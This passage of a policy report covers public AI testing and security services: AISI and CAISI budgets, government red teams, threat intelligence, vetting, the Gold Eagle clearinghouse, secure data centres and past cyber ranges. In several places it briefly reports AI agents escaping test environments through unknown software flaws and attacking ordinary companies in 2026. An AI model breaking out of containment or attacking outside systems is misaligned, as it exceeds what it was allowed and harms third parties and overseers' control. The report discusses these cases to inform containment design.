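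### AISI's £360 million and CAISI's $10 million

The New York Times reported that AISI had £360 million (about $480 million) in government backing and that CAISI would receive about $10 million in 2026. The two figures can't be compared directly because the newspaper gave no period for AISI's, which is almost certainly a total for several years.

The £240 million that AISI received in the June 2025 spending review allows a better comparison. It was part of a £2 billion AI package that runs from 2026-27 to 2029-30, according to Highways Magazine. If the £240 million covers the same four years, AISI gets £60 million a year, or about $80 million at the newspaper's exchange rate. An Associated Press report on ABC News independently supports this estimate, putting CAISI's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget.

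| Funding | Period | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, £360 million | Not stated | Unknown |
| AISI, £240 million from the 2025 spending review | Probably four years from 2026-27 | About £60 million ($80 million) |
| AISI, additional £120 million announced in October 2026 | Not stated | £30 million ($40 million) if spread over four years |
| CAISI, $10 million | One year | $10 million |

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the additional £120 million. Added to the £240 million, it makes exactly £360 million, but this seems to be a coincidence, because The New York Times published its figure months before the Treasury's announcement. If AISI spends the new money over four years, its annual budget will rise to about 12 times CAISI's.

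A gap of eight to twelve times is still very large. AISI pays staff below senior leadership up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. At that salary, CAISI's whole budget would pay for about 50 people and leave nothing for computers. Even AISI struggles to recruit against AI companies, where some of its staff gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars. OpenAI has asked US policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

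The comparison overstates the difference between the two countries' total effort. CAISI can borrow experts from other agencies, and the NSA's spending on classified benchmarks is not public. It is also hard to tell from CAISI's 40 evaluations and AISI's 30 models which body does more with its money, because an evaluation can be anything from a short benchmark to weeks of attacks on a cyber range.

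### Europe, Singapore and the international network

The European Commission and EU member states jointly fund Testing and Experimentation Facilities, which opened in 2023 for four sectors: health care, farming and food, manufacturing, and smart cities. The budget for each sector is between €40 million and €60 million over five years. A company can test a nearly finished product, such as a farm robot or software that reads medical scans, in realistic conditions with help from the facility's staff.

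These are the clearest existing example of a public facility that serves the developer. A company chooses which product to test and pays for the tests it wants, often at a reduced price if it is small. But the facilities test whether a product works in a hospital or a farm field, and are not designed to contain a model that might attack other computers. A European developer with a dangerous model would need a different kind of building and staff.

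Singapore opened its Global AI Assurance Sandbox in July 2025, after a pilot earlier that year. A government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, runs it with the AI Verify Foundation. They match companies that use generative AI in their products with specialist testing firms. A bank, for instance, might use the programme to find out whether its new chatbot gives wrong answers or reveals customers' data. The programme is useful to companies that build on somebody else's model, but it is not a sealed technical environment and was not designed for frontier developers.

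Governments also test models together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In the exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, Singapore led tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led tests for cyberattacks. The other participants were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea.

For the tests on fraud and leaks, the institutes gave agents 158 tasks, which they translated from English into eight other languages. They then compared the verdicts of two AI judges with those of human reviewers. The report identifies the models only by letters, because the institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test agents well. A developer can copy their methods, but could not have submitted its own model and received a private report.

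### What is available for a developer's own dangerous test

The table compares the facilities by who controls the test and its results. Some terms are not public, so a few entries describe the usual arrangement rather than a fixed rule.

| Facility | Who may use it | Who chooses the test | Where the model runs | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Developers with an agreement | Mainly CAISI | Varies, and can include classified sites | Government, and probably the developer in part |
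| Framework under Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer | Government | Not public | Government, and the developer "as appropriate" |
| Energy Department testbeds | Agencies, academics and partner companies | The partners and the laboratory | At the laboratory | The partners, and often the public |
| MITRE's Federal AI Sandbox | MITRE's federal sponsors | The agency | On MITRE's computers | The agency |
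| Pentagon sandboxes | Pentagon staff | Pentagon staff | On approved Pentagon systems | The Pentagon |
| AISI's evaluations | Developers that give access | AISI | Often on the developer's servers | Government, the developer and sometimes the public |
| EU testing facilities | Companies with an AI product | The company | At the test site | The company |
| Singapore's assurance sandbox | Companies using generative AI | The company and a testing firm | Usually on the company's systems | The company |

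Suppose an American start-up has trained a capable model and wants to know whether the model can break into a corporate network. The start-up could ask CAISI for an evaluation, but CAISI would have to find the staff and might not repeat the test after each change to the model. It could propose a joint project to an Energy Department laboratory and accept the delay. It could also install Inspect on its own computers the same afternoon, but it would then have to build and secure the test range itself or hire a private firm.

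Start-ups have the fewest options, because the framework under Executive Order 14409 is secret and therefore hard to plan around, and the government's other sandboxes are closed to them. Academic groups are somewhat better off, because the Energy Department's open testbeds suit people who want to publish and can wait. Large developers already receive expert attention from both AISI and CAISI.

AISI could fill part of this gap because it already knows how to build and run ranges such as The Last Ones and Zero Energy. But developers could train their models on any range they used, so AISI would have to keep one set of ranges for its own evaluations and build another for developers, with separate staff to supervise the developers' tests.

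## Which security services could governments give AI developers?

The US government already provides most kinds of protective service to other kinds of organisation. The NSA helps defence contractors, and CISA helps public bodies and companies that run critical infrastructure. An AI developer with a defence contract may qualify for some of this help, but for a developer without one, most of the services are still proposals. The table covers the US because the most detailed plans are American.

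| Service | What only a state can supply | What exists | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a developer's defences | Secret attack methods | NSA and CISA red teams for other customers | Regular attacks on AI developers |
| Threat intelligence | Knowledge gained by spying on attackers | The NSA's AI Security Center, a CISA partnership and industry groups | A sharing centre for AI companies |
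| Staff checks | Searches of intelligence files | Clearances for classified work, and checks on port workers | Checks on AI staff who do no classified work |
| Network protection | Lists of hostile addresses from secret sources | Free services for defence contractors | The same services for every frontier developer |
| Code auditing | Flaws that agencies have found and kept secret | A clearinghouse for flaws in widely used software | Audits of developers' own code |
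| Secure data centre | Guarded sites and counterintelligence | Energy Department laboratories that protect other secrets | Sites for frontier models |

### Attacks by government hackers

A developer can already hire a commercial red team to attack its offices, staff and networks. Gekker and colleagues report that these teams can imitate crime syndicates and some leading state-backed groups, but none can fully imitate the most capable states. Government hackers have unpublished techniques and secret reports on how their foreign counterparts work. They can also spend longer on an attack. CISA's red team once spent eight months attacking a single federal agency while imitating a foreign state, whereas commercial engagements typically last two or three months, according to Mitch and colleagues.

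The agency and the company's leaders would first agree on what the red team may target, usually without telling most of the security staff. The team might then trick an employee into giving up a password, move through the network and try to copy a file of model weights. Afterwards it would report each weakness and advise how to fix it. Gekker and colleagues suggest fixing urgent flaws within two weeks and other serious ones within four, then running a second attack to check the fixes.

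IFP proposes that the NSA, the CIA and the US military's Cyber Command lead such exercises every quarter for strategically important AI systems. The attackers would break into buildings, log in with employees' credentials and exploit zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the maker. The company would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. The schedule is demanding, since an operation as long as CISA's would still be running when the next two began.

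Using a zero-day exploit in an exercise could also reveal it, because the company's monitoring may record how it works. An agency that spent years looking for the flaw might prefer to keep it for spying. Gekker and colleagues describe an alternative in which the company gives the red team the access that the exploit would have provided. The exercise then tests how soon staff notice an intruder and how far the intruder gets, but it does not test the outer defences.

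Skilled attackers are scarce. Mitch and colleagues found that government red teams struggled to keep staff and faced heavy demand from the Pentagon, and that CISA lost red-team staff in early 2025. Developers may also hesitate to let government hackers into networks that hold trade secrets and customers' data. The researchers suggest starting with a "purple team" exercise, in which the attackers work openly with the company's defenders, who watch each technique as it happens.

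### Warnings from intelligence agencies

Different people in a company need different warnings. Executives need to know whether foreign states are targeting frontier models so they can decide how much to spend on security. Security managers need to know the attackers' methods, and the staff watching the network need details such as the internet addresses an attack comes from. An industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too many of these details, which companies can often get for themselves, and too little information that could guide executives.

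Secrecy makes it harder for agencies to share threat intelligence with AI developers. An agency can give a few of a developer's employees security clearances and tell them everything relevant, but they need a specially secured room for the conversation and cannot repeat most of it to colleagues. Alternatively, the agency can provide a "tearline", an unclassified summary that leaves out how it learned of the threat.

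Mitch and colleagues sketch how a tearline could work. An intelligence agency writes a summary of a phishing campaign against AI companies, and a lead agency passes it to their security teams. The teams search their systems for signs of the attack and report back, even if they find nothing. The lead agency removes the companies' names and returns the results to the intelligence agency, which then sends more detail to the companies that found something. The combined results show the intelligence agency how far the campaign has spread, which it could not learn from any single company.

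Parts of this system already exist. The NSA set up its AI Security Center in 2023, and it offers defence contractors free threat intelligence, penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) and advice on using AI securely. CISA runs the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which collects unclassified reports from companies, removes identifying details and shares the results. It has also held exercises with AI companies. Leading developers exchange some information through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Gekker and colleagues see gaps in its membership and in how much practical security detail its members share.

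Many industries have an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a membership body through which rival companies warn each other of attacks. The White House has ordered one for AI. The undated Briefly item *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* quotes the official as calling the plan "a pre-decisional memo", with no launch date.

A new centre might not improve security. Mitch and colleagues warn that companies have ignored some earlier government forums, and that important messages can be missed when there are too many. They recommend first asking developers what they need, then giving them a single federal agency to deal with, because companies find the current number of contacts confusing. CAISI is one candidate, but the researchers think CISA or the NSA might handle intelligence better.

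### Background checks on staff

A former Google engineer stole thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, and North Korean agents have used stolen identities to get remote computing jobs in the United States. Gekker and colleagues give both cases as reasons for governments to help AI companies check their staff. A clearance investigation can cover a person's debts, foreign contacts, travel and drug use, and false answers can carry legal penalties. Mitch and colleagues describe three ways to offer such checks to AI developers:

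- **A full security clearance.** The government investigates the employee and then keeps checking criminal, financial and terrorism records. Only US citizens qualify.
- **A tailored investigation.** The government looks for particular risks, such as links to a foreign intelligence service, and the company decides what to do about them. This could cover foreign nationals, but the government would need new legal powers and procedures.
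- **A name check.** The company submits names, and an agency compares them with its databases and answers "pass" or "fail" for each type of risk.

Other industries have used name checks. Port workers still undergo them, and chemical plants once had to compare their staff with a terrorism watchlist. The chemical programme identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. However, a database can be wrong or out of date, and an employee who fails a check because of an error may have no easy way to correct it. The checks also miss people who are careless, or who have no suspicious history and later sell secrets for money.

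AI companies depend heavily on foreign-born researchers, so a citizens-only vetting scheme would exclude many of the people it was meant to cover. The agency that handles security clearances also has a backlog. Limiting the checks to employees who can copy model weights or change security controls would reduce both problems. A tailored investigation seems best for these employees, provided Congress grants the necessary powers.

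### Network protection and code audits

Before a computer connects to a website, it looks up the site's numerical address. A government can run a lookup service that refuses to return addresses used by attackers, which stops many malicious programs from contacting the people who control them. An agency can block addresses it learned from secret sources without explaining how it found them. Each extra user adds little cost, and the service needs no access to a developer's models.

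However, the agency would see which sites the developer's computers look up, and an attacker can get past the filter by using a new address. The filter would also have done little to prevent the testing incidents of 2026, because the agents attacked ordinary companies whose addresses weren't on any blocklist.

The Pentagon and the NSA already give defence contractors free security services, including analysis of malicious software. In Executive Order 14409, the White House told CISA to make security tools and services easier to get for public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The order does not list AI developers among the recipients.

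A code audit looks for weaknesses in the developer's software. Auditors need to examine both the source code that programmers write and the binary code that computers run, because some suppliers provide only binary code and an attacker may have altered it. A leading laboratory can depend on billions of lines of code, far too many for people to read. IFP wants an NSA assurance centre to develop better analysis methods with CISA and pass them on to AI companies. It also wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund tools that replace insecure parts of old software or prove mathematically that a program cannot do certain things.

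Private alternatives have probably reduced the value of this service more than that of the others. A frontier model found the chain of weaknesses in AISI's research platform for less than £150, and frontier developers have the strongest models. The state's remaining advantage is its knowledge of flaws that its agencies have kept secret. If an agency told a developer about one of these flaws, the developer could protect itself, but the agency might lose a way to spy on others.

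### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 also directed the Treasury to work with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA to form a national clearinghouse for software flaws, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is supposed to stop organisations from duplicating one another's searches, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first and coordinate how patches are distributed.

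In July the White House (2026) launched it as Gold Eagle and announced that it had begun accepting reports. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) described it as a coordinator that does not direct companies to fix flaws, and noted that the administration had not specified who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. By September, the law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) named the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War (the Pentagon) as Gold Eagle's managers. The initiative works within CISA's existing system for handling flaw reports, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*.

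If a developer's agents escaped through an unknown flaw in a package server, as OpenAI's did, the developer could report the flaw to Gold Eagle. Gold Eagle would confirm the flaw, work with the software's maker on a patch and tell other users, who might include rival developers, how urgently they need the patch. The first developer would gain little from its own report, but it would benefit when others reported flaws in software it used.

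Reporting software flaws could carry legal risk. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) pointed out that the order did not protect participants from liability. It also did not settle whether the public could obtain their reports under freedom of information law, or whether regulators could use the reports against them. A company would therefore have more reason to report flaws in other people's software than in its own.

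Experts who spoke to Geller for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises about the clearinghouse were overblown, but that it could help organisations decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. Even if the clearinghouse works well, it will not check how a particular developer has set up its network or who can reach its model weights.

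### Secure data centres and the plan to reach SL5

In an IFP essay, Sella Nevo combines most of these services in a plan for a national "sprint" towards SL5, the level of protection meant to withstand the most capable states. Nevo wants the White House to coordinate the work across government over two to three years. The plan is meant to have the tools ready in case a model becomes vital to national security, because building them after that point would take years. Developers would not have to adopt every protection at once.

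The largest part of the plan is a data centre that could both run frontier models at full scale and resist those states. According to IFP, no such facility exists. It proposes three stages:

1. CAISI, the Pentagon and the Energy Department study what an SL5 site would require, and whether they could convert an existing building.
2. The Pentagon or the Energy Department supports small prototypes that can run a finished model but not train a large one from scratch.
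3. The government and private companies build full-scale sites, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government owns them, and they operate under partnerships similar to those at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

Engineers could also use the prototypes to test individual protections and train staff before anyone committed to a full-scale design. The prototypes would also run sensitive work for government clients. A developer who discovered after training a model that it needed much stronger protection would have nowhere to move it today, and in an emergency the prototypes could house it.

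Gekker and colleagues argue that only a government can designate a site for classified protection and provide counterintelligence against foreign agents who try to infiltrate it. A private company could build thick walls and disconnect its computers from the internet on its own. Governments also have technology that detects tampering with hardware or limits the signals hardware gives off, but IFP notes that the United States has been reluctant to share some of it. Even if it shared the technology, tamper-resistant hardware for AI would need further work. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates of 18 months to four years for a version that could resist the most capable states.

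Even at $20 billion, the low end of "tens of billions", full-scale sites would cost about 250 times AISI's estimated annual budget before the increase announced in October. A sealed site makes most sense for a model that only a few people use. A model that serves millions of customers needs a connection to the outside world, and Gekker and colleagues warn that an attacker could use a model's answers to train a close imitation without access to its weights.

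The prototypes are therefore the stronger part of the proposal. They would meet the emergency need for a single model, and their results would show whether the full-scale sites are worth the money.

### How experts ranked the priorities

In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues published an agenda that compares these services with other ways of improving AI security. They interviewed five experts to draw up a first list of projects. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society then added ideas and scored the projects for importance, and seven more experts estimated the effort each would take. The final list had 68 projects.

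Public-private partnerships to fund large security investments came sixth for importance. Sharing intelligence with AI developers came second, just behind a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI. Background checks missed the top ten for importance but came tenth for cost-effectiveness, which the researchers calculated as

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

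Specifications for top-tier red-teaming came second on that measure. The partnerships missed the top ten, largely because they would take so much effort.

The exact ranks are not very reliable. Participants scored importance from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 4 as 10 points and a 5 as 100. At most 14 people scored each project, so changing one score from 4 to 5 would raise a project's average by at least six points, which is more than the gap between fifth and ninth place. A single changed score could have moved the partnerships up to fourth or out of the top ten.

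Some authors also have a financial interest in the results. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo co-founded Irregular and own shares in it, and Irregular's researchers helped to design the interviews and the workshop. According to the disclosure, the recommendations on partnerships and red-teaming specifications, among others, could expand Irregular's market. Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents and could benefit from the recommendations on agents. RAND had reviewers without such interests examine the paper, and showed them the disclosures first.

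The agenda's timetable bears more directly on the case for state help than its rankings do, and may have influenced it more. Gekker and colleagues estimate that AI companies could reach SL3 in about one year and SL4 in two to three years through private investment. They expect SL5 to require active support from national security agencies and to take at least five years, which means 2031 at the earliest, counting from July 2026. The specialists who wrote the chapter on partnerships supplied these estimates, and the workshop did not score them. The estimates also give the IFP plan little independent support, because Sella Nevo is a senior author of the agenda.

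### Voluntary help and binding standards

Besides red-teaming, intelligence sharing and staff checks, the voluntary package that Mitch and colleagues set out in 2025 includes help with technical standards. They compared 126 security measures from RAND's scale with five existing sets of standards and guidance, and found that several important measures had no detailed standard, including regular attempts by an assessment team to steal the weights. Developers that want to follow good practice in these areas have to work out for themselves what it is, so NIST could help every developer at once by writing the missing standards.

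The researchers rated this package lowest for security and binding government standards highest. But the binding scheme they describe uses some of the same services. NSA or CISA red teams could run simulated attacks on the developers of the most powerful models and report the results to a regulator. The regulator could give a company 30 days to fix a critical failure, fine it if it did not, and eventually suspend its work on high-risk models. The low rating therefore reflects the package's voluntary terms more than the quality of the services.

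Whether a service is voluntary or compulsory matters more for some services than for others. Most developers would want a warning that foreign spies were targeting them, so a voluntary scheme could reach nearly all of them. But a company that suspects its defences are weak has the most to fear from a red team's results, so it might decline a voluntary test. A compulsory test would reach that company, though the company might cooperate only as far as the law required.

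## What have earlier public test facilities achieved?

Governments ran shared test facilities long before AI developers needed them. The Pentagon tests military systems on simulated networks at its National Cyber Range, while Estonia and some American universities run ranges that civilians can also use. Government hackers at a laboratory in Idaho attacked industrial control systems that private companies brought to them. The oldest of these facilities were the wind tunnels where government engineers tested American aircraft before and during the Second World War.

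Operators usually report activity, such as the number of events held or people trained. These counts measure how much a facility is used, but not whether its security tests make anything safer, which is their purpose. To show that, an operator would need evidence that testers found a weakness, the owner fixed it, and the fix held when somebody attacked again.

| Facility | Main users | Activity | Best evidence of effect |
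|---|---|---|---|
| National Cyber Range | Weapons programmes and military cyber teams | 58 events in fiscal year 2016 | Little, because its budget measures count capacity |
| Estonian ranges | NATO members and Estonian agencies | Over 3,500 people trained in 2022 | New sponsors kept paying for them |
| National SCADA Test Bed | Makers of industrial control systems | 15 systems tested | Six more secure products |
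| Wartime wind tunnels | US Army, US Navy and aircraft makers | Most wartime aircraft types | Measured cuts in air resistance |

### How the National Cyber Range separates its customers

DARPA began work on the National Cyber Range in 2009 as part of a national cybersecurity initiative. Pentagon organisations ran seven large experiments on it during a one-year trial, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *National Cyber Range Completes Beta Phase*. In October 2012 the Pentagon transferred the range to its Test Resource Management Center, which oversees military test sites. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin operated the range in Orlando, Florida.

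The Test Resource Management Center's archived web page *National Cyber Range* describes how the range runs a test. The customer and the range's staff first agree on what to test and what network the test needs. Staff then set aside part of the hardware, build the network on it and connect any equipment the customer has brought. Sensors record the data the customer asked for. Afterwards, staff write a report and wipe every machine so that the next customer can use the same hardware at a different level of secrecy.

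The range could originally run four separate tests at once, at classification levels up to top secret. Customers could release live malicious software without restriction, because staff isolated each test and cleaned the machines afterwards. Each customer owned the data from its test, and staff could share it only with the customer's approval.

A shared AI facility would need this kind of separation and cleaning, and the range shows that one operator can provide both for customers with very different secrets. However, its customers were all government organisations, and military programmes have little reason to steal each other's designs. AI developers are commercial rivals, so they would probably want someone other than the operator to verify the separation.

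AI agents would also be harder to contain than most malicious software, which does what its author programmed it to do. An agent can look for a way out that nobody planned, as OpenAI's agents did when they found unknown flaws in a package server. At the National Cyber Range, such an agent might try the several connections that let customers take part from other sites over military test networks. *Test & Evaluation Lessons Learned at the National Cyber Range* (Tamburello, 2016), written by the range's deputy director, presents these links as an advantage that makes the range's location irrelevant. For a dangerous AI test, an operator might have to give up remote access and bring everyone to the site.

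Requiring staff to wipe everything also has a drawback. Anthropic discovered its 2026 incidents by searching the records of old tests. If an AI facility deleted its own copies after every event, only the developer could make such a search, and an outside investigator would depend on the developer having kept the records. A sealed archive that neither the facility nor the developer could open alone would preserve the evidence, but it would also mean storing secrets for longer.

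### What the range cost and what it changed

The range cost $19.7 million to run in fiscal year 2016, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017). That is about twice CAISI's budget for 2026. The range hosted 58 events in fiscal year 2016, so each cost an average of about $340,000, not counting anything customers spent on their own staff and equipment.

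Use of the range grew quickly. It hosted more than 140 events in its first four years under the new management, about 40% of them in the fourth year. The events included security tests of the P-8A Poseidon patrol aircraft and the MQ-4C Triton drone. Training, mostly for teams that defend military networks or attack enemy ones, took up 53% of the available capacity.

Much of the money pays for expertise. Tamburello reported that most customers wanted the range's staff to design the test, run it and analyse the results, while a minority needed only computers. Small AI developers would probably want the same service, so a government that budgeted only for hardware would leave out the part they need most.

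The budget document also says the Pentagon would judge the range by its increase in computing power, the number of events it could support and the number of similar facilities available. The range could do well on all three measures even if no customer fixed a flaw. Southern Maryland News Net's *Navy Unveils New National Cyber Range to Bolster Defense Cybersecurity* describes the benefits of a later site as new jobs and more than $20 million in revenue for the county, which the site could also bring without any customer fixing a flaw.

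Wider military testing gives some idea of the problem the range was meant to address. In fiscal year 2013, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) found 400 vulnerabilities in 33 systems. Defense Daily's *DOT&E Finds More Than 400 Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* reported that programmes could have found about 90% of them during development. This is a good argument for a range that programmes can use early, when flaws cost less to fix.

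But in 2018, six years after the transfer, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that testers still routinely found flaws in new weapons that could make their missions fail, some as basic as weak passwords. Programme officials believed their systems were secure and dismissed some results as unrealistic. GAO's findings show that a test changes little if the owner can ignore the result. They don't show that the range failed, because GAO looked at weapons testing as a whole and not every programme had used the range.

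DOT&E dealt with this by testing again. According to DOT&E (2019), its assessment teams told a system's owner exactly how they had broken in, offered help with repairs and later returned to check that the same attack no longer worked. An AI facility could do the same at little extra cost, because an operator can store the design of a simulated network and rebuild it for the second test. The share of attacks that fail the second time would also measure success much better than the number of events.

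### Capacity and waiting times

In December 2015, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2015), the Pentagon's internal auditor, concluded that four Pentagon cyber ranges, including the National Cyber Range, could not meet growing demand. The military was forming 133 cyber teams, and each had to complete a joint exercise every year. Officials at the National Cyber Range had expected demand to exceed their capacity in fiscal year 2015, and significantly so in fiscal year 2016. The auditor also found that the group overseeing the ranges had no full plan for deciding whose needs came first.

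The group's chairman disputed the finding, replying that "no one has been turned away". The auditor accepted that the ranges had supported the joint exercises of fiscal years 2012 to 2014. Both may have been right, because the auditor was mostly concerned with the future. A range can also accept every request but make customers wait or settle for a smaller test, and the chairman's statement would not cover anyone who never applied.

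A major exercise usually needed 8 to 12 months of planning, and a complex one could need 18. These exercises involved many organisations, so a test of one product would be quicker. Officials in charge of testing during development told the auditor that a test took weeks to months.

The range seems to have had little spare capacity in 2016. The Office of the Secretary of Defense put its use that year at 125% of the capacity originally provided. This probably means that five test beds were in use instead of the planned four, because *Addressing the Infrastructure Needs for Cybersecurity T&E* (Ferguson, 2017) gives five as the number for that year. The range hosted 58 events, so an average event could have used one test bed for four and a half weeks at most, including the time to build and wipe the network. Training demand also nearly used up the spending limit in Lockheed Martin's contract,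 and the Army had to extend the contract, according to Defense Daily's *Amid Heavy Operational Tempo, Lockheed Martin Awarded Extension For National Cyber Range*.

The Pentagon responded by expanding. A 2016 upgrade let the Orlando site run eight events at once, and the U.S. Army's *Performance Work Statement (PWS) for National Cyber Range Complex (NCRC)* (2017) named tentative locations for more sites in Florida, Maryland and South Carolina. In the best case, Ferguson expected 32 test beds and 300 to 400 events a year by fiscal year 2019. But according to HigherGov's *Joint Mission Environment Test Capability (JMETC)*, the budget request for fiscal year 2026 still included work to bring two of the new sites to full operation and to open a third. By then, the budget line that pays for the ranges and a wider test network had grown from $27 million in 2014 to $211 million. DOT&E's annual report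 of March 2026 still listed cyber among the gaps in the Pentagon's ability to test.

Private companies face long waits at other military sites. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that defence firms have needed up to 18 months to book an Army range for testing new technology, and that the Army wants to cut this to 30 days by opening more bases to them. These ranges test physical equipment such as missiles, so safety and land limit the number of tests. A cyber range needs no land, but shortages of specialists and secure rooms can also limit its tests.

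AI developers could not tolerate such delays. AISI published its results for GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nine weeks apart. A developer that had to spend eight months planning a test would be testing a model it had already replaced. An AI facility would have to keep standard networks ready and some capacity free for urgent work, which means paying for staff and machines that are sometimes idle. It should also avoid sharing those staff and machines with the armed forces, since the National Cyber Range gave more than half its capacity to training and supported military operations on request.

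### Civilian users in Estonia and Ohio

Estonia's defence ministry set up a foundation called CR14, which runs three ranges, according to e-Estonia, the government's site about its digital services. One serves Estonian public bodies, another NATO members, and the third, the Open Cyber Range, serves companies and start-ups.

The NATO range exists mainly for exercises. The Estonian Defence Forces were operating it when the US military's European Command (EUCOM) published *Cyber Estonia*, an article about it and Locked Shields, a large annual defence exercise. Such exercises take a lot of preparation, and Estonia later hired two companies to automate some of it, according to Shephard Media's *Estonia to develop command platform for NATO Cyber Range*.

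CR14 measures its success by the size of its training and exercises. In an interview with the start-up community LIFT99 (2023), it estimated that it had trained more than 3,500 experts in 2022. Its trade fair advertisement, *Cyber Exercises and Trainings* (2025), mentions exercises with more than 6,000 participants and 8,000 attacks. These numbers are good evidence that governments value the ranges enough to keep sending people, but they do little to show that those people later defended their networks better.

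The Open Cyber Range is more relevant to AI developers. The Estonian Ministry of Defence's *Open Cyber Range* describes a platform where companies can develop and test products and hold exercises. Innovation Norway, a Norwegian state agency, paid for the project, and an Estonian and a Norwegian university helped create it. IDA's *Open Cyber Range*, an announcement of a talk by CR14's chief executive, says the platform would help small and medium-sized firms and be fully operational in spring 2024.

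Evidence that small firms used CR14 is hard to find. Its published totals don't separate them from other users, and most of the customers it names are governments and military alliances. A small firm may need more than access, because it has to know what to test and spare an engineer to do it. An AI facility should count its small users separately from the start, so that heavy use by a few large customers doesn't hide a lack of small ones.

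CR14 has found money beyond the Norwegian grant. Via Satellite (2025) reported that in January 2025 a group of Estonian companies and the University of Tartu signed a contract worth several million euros with the European Space Agency for a space cyber range at CR14's premises, due to open in 2026. According to Nortal, a technology company, CR14 also leads CITADEL Range, a €60.4 million European project meant to make ranges more realistic and cheaper to build.

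However, the new sponsors are paying for space security and military training, not for small companies to test their products. A foundation can survive the end of a grant by taking on such work, even as the service the grant created shrinks. If a government wanted an AI facility to keep serving start-ups and academics, it would probably have to fund their access separately.

More US states are setting up ranges, often at universities. The Ohio Cyber Range Institute at the University of Cincinnati held a four-day exercise in the summer of 2026 with the National Guard, state agencies and private companies, according to Route Fifty's *How cyber ranges can help build trust in AI* (2026). The companies came to practise defending networks rather than to have products tested. The exercise shows that the institute can attract civilians, but not whether it could operate without public money.

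Universities have their own reason to maintain a testing range, because students who work on one become more attractive to employers. This makes universities natural hosts for academic AI research. But they would be a poor place to test an unreleased frontier model, since a range that trains many students is hard to secure against spies.

The people who run such programmes find their value hard to measure. Zach Tudor, a director at Idaho National Laboratory, said at the conference covered by Route Fifty that a range would first have to define what a security team should be able to do, and then asked, "How do you measure something when it's evolving?" Another speaker complained that ranges can feel static. AI testers can make comparisons more easily because they can give an old model and a new one the same task on the same network, though they still have to replace the network when every new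 model can beat it.

### The National SCADA Test Bed

Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems let people in a control room watch and operate distant equipment, such as the switches on a power grid. Their makers designed many of them for closed networks, and connecting them to the internet exposed them to hackers. The Department of Energy explained that neither the makers nor the power companies could easily look for weaknesses, because it is difficult to test a system while it is running a real grid.

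The Energy Department set up the National SCADA Test Bed to solve this problem, and Idaho National Laboratory carried out assessments for it. Companies took part voluntarily. The control system maker Telvent (2007) announced that it would supply its main product and technical support, and that it had written the test plan with the laboratory. Government specialists would attack the product, and industrial users would check that the attacks were realistic. The laboratory also published a generic plan, *Vendor System Vulnerability Testing Test Plan*, to show other companies what to expect.

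Siemens provided its Spectrum Power TG product to Idaho National Laboratory, which tested it from 6 April to 30 June 2011. The summary in *Siemens-INL SCADA System Assessments* states that the testers found vulnerabilities, evaluated them and recommended ways to reduce the risk. The laboratory reported the results to Siemens to guide its work on the software. The summary does not cover what Siemens then fixed.

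The Department of Energy's *NSTB Summarizes Vulnerable Areas Commonly Found in Energy Control Systems* reports that the flaws found across the programme ranged from ordinary computer security problems to weaknesses in the protocols that control systems use to communicate. Idaho National Laboratory published the common flaws in a series of reports. Its *Vulnerability Analysis of Energy Delivery Systems* (2011) covers assessments from 2003 to 2010 and gives advice on avoiding the flaws that testers routinely found. Companies that had never sent a product to Idaho could use these reports to check their own products.

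The best evidence that companies acted on the results is an Energy Department account in the trade magazine Automation World. By the time of that account, the programme had tested four components and 15 control systems, including systems from ABB, Areva, General Electric, Siemens and Telvent. The participating companies had developed six new "hardened" systems as a result. The National Cyber Range's budget measures do not describe any such changes to products.

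This evidence is still limited, because the Energy Department was reporting on its own programme and did not compare participants with companies that did not take part. Participants volunteered, so they may have cared more about security and would have improved their products anyway. A hardened product also protects only the power companies that install it, and they often keep a control system for many years before replacing it.

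### Who could see the Idaho results

The laboratory and Siemens worked under a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. Such agreements can keep results confidential, which encourages companies to take part, since a published list of unfixed flaws would help attackers and competitors. But the power companies that had bought the product could not read the full results either.

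In 2011 an outside researcher, Dillon Beresford, found serious flaws in Siemens controllers. *Are National Lab security assessments complete?*, a post on the trade magazine website Control Global, asks whether the Idaho laboratory had already found them in 2008. If it had, the government left the controllers' users without a warning for three years; if not, those users may have trusted an assessment that covered less than they thought. The post offers no proof of either, and an outsider could not tell which was true because the agreement kept both the results and the scope of the test confidential.

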